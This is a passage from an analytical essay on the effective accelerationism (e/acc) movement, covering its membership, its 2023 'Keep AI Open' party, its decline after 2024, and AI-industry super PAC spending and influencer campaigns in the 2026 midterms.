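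Her main example was *The AI Doc*, a 2026 film in which the director, Daniel Roher, tries to work out what sort of world his child will grow up in. The film gave a substantial part to "optimists", and she thought Beff Jezos had perhaps the most screen time of them. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* reports that Roher also interviewed Bender and Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a critical history of OpenAI, so the film did not simply set e/acc against AI safety. But a film that moves between fear and hope needs hopeful people, and Beff Jezos was a well-known one. In *Movie Review*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz wrote that the film had given both sides what they most wanted, and reported that Beff Jezos found it good and fairly balanced.

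Film-makers still sought out Verdon after most people had stopped using the label. Manifold's long 2026 interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, was a collaboration with the makers of another documentary, *Machine God*. This supports Grace's point that media interest in e/acc's founder can continue with little visible movement behind him.

Several readers broadly agreed with her. A comment on worldspiritsockpuppet called e/acc a joke whose most visible supporters had been useful to venture capitalists, while everyone else treated its silliest members as typical. The comments also compared it to older "/acc" ideologies with about ten posters each that people took half seriously because of borrowed prestige. Another reader thought e/acc was visible mainly because its members were loud and sounded like film villains, and advised critics to limit their replies to avoid giving them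 more publicity.

Others thought she had looked for the wrong kind of movement. One, inspired by Beff Jezos, knew many supporters on X and said that e/acc seemed not to exist because it was so decentralised and its members didn't always use the name. Another argued that anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will want AI sooner, and that many people in technology hold this view without spending hours defending it on forums. A third person replied that such optimism about AI is too broad to count as e/acc, since the founders' notes call for hastening a technological singularity that many optimists don't expect.

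The disagreement is partly about who counts as part of e/acc. If everyone who wants faster AI counts, it has a large constituency, but the founders and investors can't claim to have created it. Grace may well be right that e/acc has very few supporters if it includes only people who accept the founders' cosmology. Inconsistent beliefs don't settle the matter, because the Tea Party drew large crowds even while its members and national spokesmen disagreed about its purpose.

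Grace was also writing late, in 2026, when few people still used the label. Even if the movement barely existed by then, it could have been considerably larger in 2023. Some readers remembered well-attended meetings in London that had since stopped. Her account of journalists' motives fits the coverage of the OpenAI crisis well, but it fits poorly with the spring of 2023, when reporters needed critics of AI safety and went to Bender. She also belongs to the side that e/acc attacks, so she has some reason to prefer a small opponent.

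## Who the members were, and what happened after 2024

E/acc had members as well as famous admirers. Several hundred people went to its party in San Francisco in November 2023, and its London meetups were large enough that someone still recalled them in 2026. But members had little to do except post online and attend events, and by 2026 few people still used the label. By then investors were spending heavily on a similar cause through professional political committees.

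### The "Keep AI Open" party

OpenAI held its first developer conference in San Francisco on 6 November 2023. That night hundreds of AI enthusiasts packed into a nightclub, which MusicTech's *Grimes performs at event calling for looser AI rules* (2023) identifies as 1015 Folsom. In *This A.I. Subculture's Motto*, the full version of his New York Times column, Roose (2023) called the evening "a coming-out bash of sorts" for e/acc. The crowd was mostly young and male, and a big banner read "Accelerate or Die".

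Roose wrote that the guests danced to a set by Grimes. The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party* (2023), which drew on the San Francisco Standard, reported that only seven of the more than 300 guests were dancing.

The event drew three hundred people, a good turnout for an idea that had begun seventeen months earlier with five or ten listeners, but not everyone came for e/acc. The Fader called the party the "unofficial official" afterparty of the conference, although OpenAI did not sponsor it, so developers already in town had a reason to go. Others presumably came for Grimes, who told the crowd that people needed to find ways to be safer about AI.

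Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party, according to Dodds, who named no other sponsor. The movement's largest known event therefore relied at least partly on its founder's company.

Rohan Pandey organised a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known start-up founders and investors. He wasn't part of the original circle, and had discovered e/acc only in May or June 2023, a couple of months after Andreessen first spoke with its founders in public. But he told Dodds that e/acc's ethics attracted him, so he doesn't seem to have joined because of a celebrity.

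Roose also mentioned hackathons in the Bay Area and beyond. One reader of Katja Grace's 2026 post remembered large e/acc meetups in London, and said these had stopped but smaller ones continued under different names. A group that met regularly so far from Andreessen and Tan would be good evidence of an independent base, but the reader gave no dates, organisers or attendance figures.

### Founders, engineers and anonymous posters

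Most of the members reporters interviewed ran or invested in start-ups. Julie Fredrickson, an investor, told Roose that e/acc was "a fun shorthand" for a future that put progress first. Rochelle Shen, a founder, thought effective altruist parties were stuffy and the e/acc crowd was fun to be around. Amjad Masad liked e/acc as a "meme counterweight" to gloom about AI. Roose pointed out that these opinions were about e/acc's mood, not its ideas.

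Some members did not work on AI. The Free Press profiled Augustus Doricko, a 23-year-old whose company, Rainmaker, used drones to seed clouds and bring rain to farmland. He described e/acc as his generation's revolt against the apocalyptic thinking it had grown up with, including about climate change. The New Atlantis argued that e/acc appealed to people like him because it answered public criticism of the whole technology industry. The movement also drew older enthusiasts. One, who writes Turing Church, had called himself an Extropian since the 1990s, and reported in December 2023 that many people he liked were adding the e/acc tag to their profiles.

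These portraits probably make founders look more common than they were, because founders have companies to publicise and are happy to give their names, while engineers who post under pseudonyms to avoid their employers' notice have good reason to avoid reporters. A 2026 essay on the movement's death described a wider mix of small business-software founders, famous venture capitalists and far-right posters who enjoyed the attention and the money from X's payments to popular accounts.

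Another of Grace's readers sorted e/acc's supporters into three groups by belief. He thought very few believed humans deserved to be replaced. A larger group, he thought, shouted "accelerate at all costs" because it made a better slogan than their real opinions, and the largest group wanted open-source AI and suspected that proposed regulation would mainly centralise power. This was one person's guess, but it fits the 2023 interviews better than the founders' cosmology does.

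The movement's audience at the end of 2023 was certainly bigger than its membership. The Free Press reported that the founders' Twitter Spaces, which had started with fewer than ten listeners, were drawing up to 10,000 several times a week. That figure is a peak from the month when Forbes named Verdon, and it may include everyone who dropped in for a minute. Those who listened also did not necessarily agree with what they heard.

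The Free Press also quoted an unnamed source who said that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who threatened to resign unless Sam Altman returned were "of the e/acc mindset". If true, most of the company's staff sympathized with e/acc. But employees could have wanted Altman back out of loyalty or fear for their jobs, without holding any view about the speed of technology. There is better evidence for only one person's sympathy, since Will DePue, who worked at OpenAI, designed e/acc's logo.

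### The 15% figure

A survey of people who used the tag would have settled much of this. Mowshowitz reported that roughly 15% shared the acceptance of human extinction that he attributed to Verdon, but that figure isn't enough to settle it because he gave no sample size or question wording, and the surveys could not be traced.

The sample's size and selection both matter. In a random sample of 100 tag-users, a result of 15% would mean that the true share was probably between about 8% and 22%. If the surveys were Twitter polls, no such range would apply, because respondents choose themselves. Opponents and people answering as a joke can vote too, and both would be tempted by a question about human extinction.

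The wording matters at least as much. One defender of Verdon, replying to Mowshowitz, said that if an asteroid killed every human, e/acc would consider it good for conscious machines to survive, since some conscious life is better than none. Many people could agree with that and still be horrified by a plan to build machines that were likely to kill everyone. Support would probably have been far above 15% if the poll question had been about the asteroid, and might have been lower than 15% if it had been about the plan.

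So the figure weakly supports the view that most members were milder than their founder. The interviews support it better, because none of the supporters Roose quoted mentioned replacing humanity, though they might well have kept quiet about it when speaking to The New York Times.

### Meme or movement

Mike Solana described e/acc as "not even a movement" but a funny meme. Mowshowitz called this gaslighting, arguing that memes do not come with manifestos or demands for loyalty.

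One of his readers disliked Solana's statement but thought the reply failed. The reader said that groups who share a meme do both, and that a meme might turn its fans into rude fanatics before it created any movement. Sports fans, for example, wear badges, and some hate the other team.

McCarthy and Zald distinguish a movement's adherents, who share its opinions, from its constituents, who give it time or money. This distinction makes the dispute easier to settle. E/acc had adherents, but its only constituents were the founders, who ran Spaces and wrote texts, and a few people like Pandey, who organised events. It had no organisation for others to support, except perhaps the merchandise shop, which The Free Press said Verdon ran himself.

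Solana was therefore right about most people who used the tag, and Mowshowitz was right about the small group that created it. Each also had a reason to prefer his answer. Solana wanted Verdon to look harmless, because Forbes had just treated him as the leader of something powerful. Mowshowitz wanted readers to take Verdon's stated beliefs seriously, which they would be less likely to do if they thought he was joking.

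Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, told Roose that he had liked e/acc as an "ironic countermovement" but that it seemed to be turning into an earnest libertarian one. Others offered variants. Grimes proposed "a/acc", for aligned acceleration, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, favoured "d/acc", which combines optimism about technology with serious attention to its risks. According to Turing Church, Verdon welcomed the variants and described e/acc as a framework that others could "fork", the programmers' term for copying a piece of software and changing it. Because anyone may copy the framework, it is hard for an investor to take over, but also hard to keep unified.

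### After the 2024 election

According to Mowshowitz, the writer Alexey Guzey predicted in December 2023 that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz himself thought people would move on to a different label within a year. If the 2026 essay is right that the movement peaked in the summer of 2024, Guzey's prediction was only a little early.

Donald Trump won that November with the support of Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and commentators have since disagreed about whether accelerationists won with him. Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, argued that they had, because the administration's effort to clear obstacles to AI and Elon Musk's attempt to replace civil servants with AI systems shared a strategy of rapid, technology-driven change. 404 Media argued that the industry had backed Trump for acceleration but got a "decel" president.

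Metcalf's argument provides little information about e/acc's members. He grouped Verdon and Andreessen with Nick Land, the investor Peter Thiel and the monarchist blogger Curtis Yarvin, and conceded that one could call the result "irredeemably incoherent". He also described e/acc as well funded without naming any funders. Even if he was right about the government, a few wealthy men could have brought such ideas to Washington without help from the people who had gone to 1015 Folsom.

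Writers outside the movement kept using its name. In *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, published in *Science*, Okolo (2025) called effective accelerationism the most prominent form of the belief that AI should advance without restraint. This is poor evidence that people were still joining, because academic articles often describe a subculture after its members have begun to leave.

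Verdon, the founder, remained active. A reader of the 2026 essay mentioned that Verdon had debated Buterin about a month earlier, with Verdon defending e/acc and Buterin d/acc. Documentary makers also interviewed Verdon. The clearest evidence of ordinary members is the small London meetups, which no longer use the movement's name.

### Why the label faded

E/acc may have declined because its backers left. If the movement depended on elite attention, its membership should have shrunk after Andreessen and Tan lost interest. Nobody seems to have recorded whether or when either man dropped the tag, so it is impossible to say which happened first. Andreessen may have stopped promoting the cause under that name, but he clearly had not lost interest in it. In August 2025, about a year after e/acc's supposed peak, he was still discussing its ideas on his firm's website, and he gave $12.5 million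 to a new political committee that campaigned for light regulation of AI.

A reader of the 2026 essay suggested instead that e/acc faded because it had won, since Trump's election seemed to give the technology industry the freedom to build that e/acc had wanted. He compared it to Dada and Futurism, art movements that shocked people at first and mattered less once the world had moved in their direction. The timing fits, since the decline began around the time of the election. But within a year of Trump's victory, investors raised more than $100 million because states were passing their own AI laws, so they probably did not think the fight was won. Verdon's larger aim, a civilisation that uses ever more energy and spreads to the stars, was also far from achieved.

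The essay itself offered a more convincing version of this idea, which is that believing in AI stopped distinguishing a person once AI became ordinary. Students who had raved about each new model now worried about finding work, and start-up founders complained that anyone could copy their products. If the tag was worth displaying only while it set people apart, that would explain why they dropped it, though it was free, without renouncing anything. This explanation doesn't depend on the movement having won politically.

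A reader of Grace's post thought that e/acc gave its members nothing to do. He said that only posting separated an e/acc from any other technology enthusiast, and that movements survive by giving people tasks that feel important. Effective altruists could donate part of their income or change careers, but e/acc told engineers to build things, which many already did for a salary. Chris Prucha of Notion called GrowSF, a separate San Francisco campaign that Tan supported, e/acc's "first physical manifestation".

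The Tea Party's local groups held meetings and kept going for two years after reporters began to lose interest. E/acc, by contrast, gave its members little to do, which can explain why it could not keep them once the excitement had passed. But it had offered them equally little in 2022 and 2023, when it was growing, so the lack of activity cannot explain why the excitement passed when it did. Members most likely left because the tag stopped being distinctive and they had no local group, job or duty to keep them.

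This makes e/acc's decline poor evidence that it was a front. A front collapses when its sponsor stops paying, but in this case the best-known investor was paying out far more than before, though to a different recipient.

### Leading the Future

Andreessen's money went to Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future launched in August 2025. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that its launch press release called it "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". It wanted light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws.

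The super PAC's donors are on the public record. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025 alone, according to Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political spending. NOTUS (2026) also named as donors the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, the venture capitalist who had interviewed Verdon about e/acc. The super PAC said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. After a further $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, it had more than $51 million on hand in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

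Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, also has significant backing from an AI company, Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

The two networks opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores was a candidate. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, over half of what Extropic raised in its seed round, and Public First spent even more to support him. Piper found that Bores gained support after the attacks began, and he told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He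 lost the primary in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future was more careful after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

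The wider results were no better for the industry. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, written the morning after the vote, White (2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result. Cryptocurrency groups supplied about two-thirds of that money, so the count is only a rough guide to AI's influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), she explained that such groups improve their win rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also concluded that well-funded pro-acceleration groups had struggled to turn money into victories. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night, Stan reported, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

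### Build American AI and paid influencers

Leading the Future has an affiliate called Build American AI, a "dark-money" group that does not have to name its donors. In 2026, WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* traced a lifestyle influencer's video to funding from this group. The video was part of a campaign in which lifestyle influencers first promoted the American AI industry and American innovation. Marketing agencies then offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat.

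This is much closer to astroturfing than anything on record about e/acc. A sponsor paid people with friendly audiences to deliver its message, and the group's public filings did not show whose money it was. Whether a particular video deceived anyone depends on how clearly the influencer labelled it as an advertisement.

The super PAC Leading the Future was less open about its spending than about its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sledge, which found that the PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleged that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. The PAC did not respond to Sledge's questions.

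Sponsorship on this scale was hard to hide completely. The super PAC had to file reports. Build American AI did not, but its agencies had to approach influencers, any of whom could describe the offer to a journalist. There is no comparable evidence of agencies, offers or payments to posters in e/acc.

The message also differed from e/acc's. Leading the Future asked for one policy, a national rulebook that would override the states, and Build American AI talked about innovation and China. Neither campaign seems to have drawn on thermodynamics or Beff Jezos. To persuade voters, investors hired political professionals and lifestyle influencers, which suggests that they did not see e/acc's members as a constituency worth mobilising.

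Andreessen and Lonsdale both praised e/acc before they paid for a political campaign. Their donations show that they were willing to spend money on AI policy in 2025, but not that either man paid anyone to post in 2022 or 2023. The FEC filings don't rule out such payments, because a private gift to a pseudonymous Twitter user would not have appeared in them.
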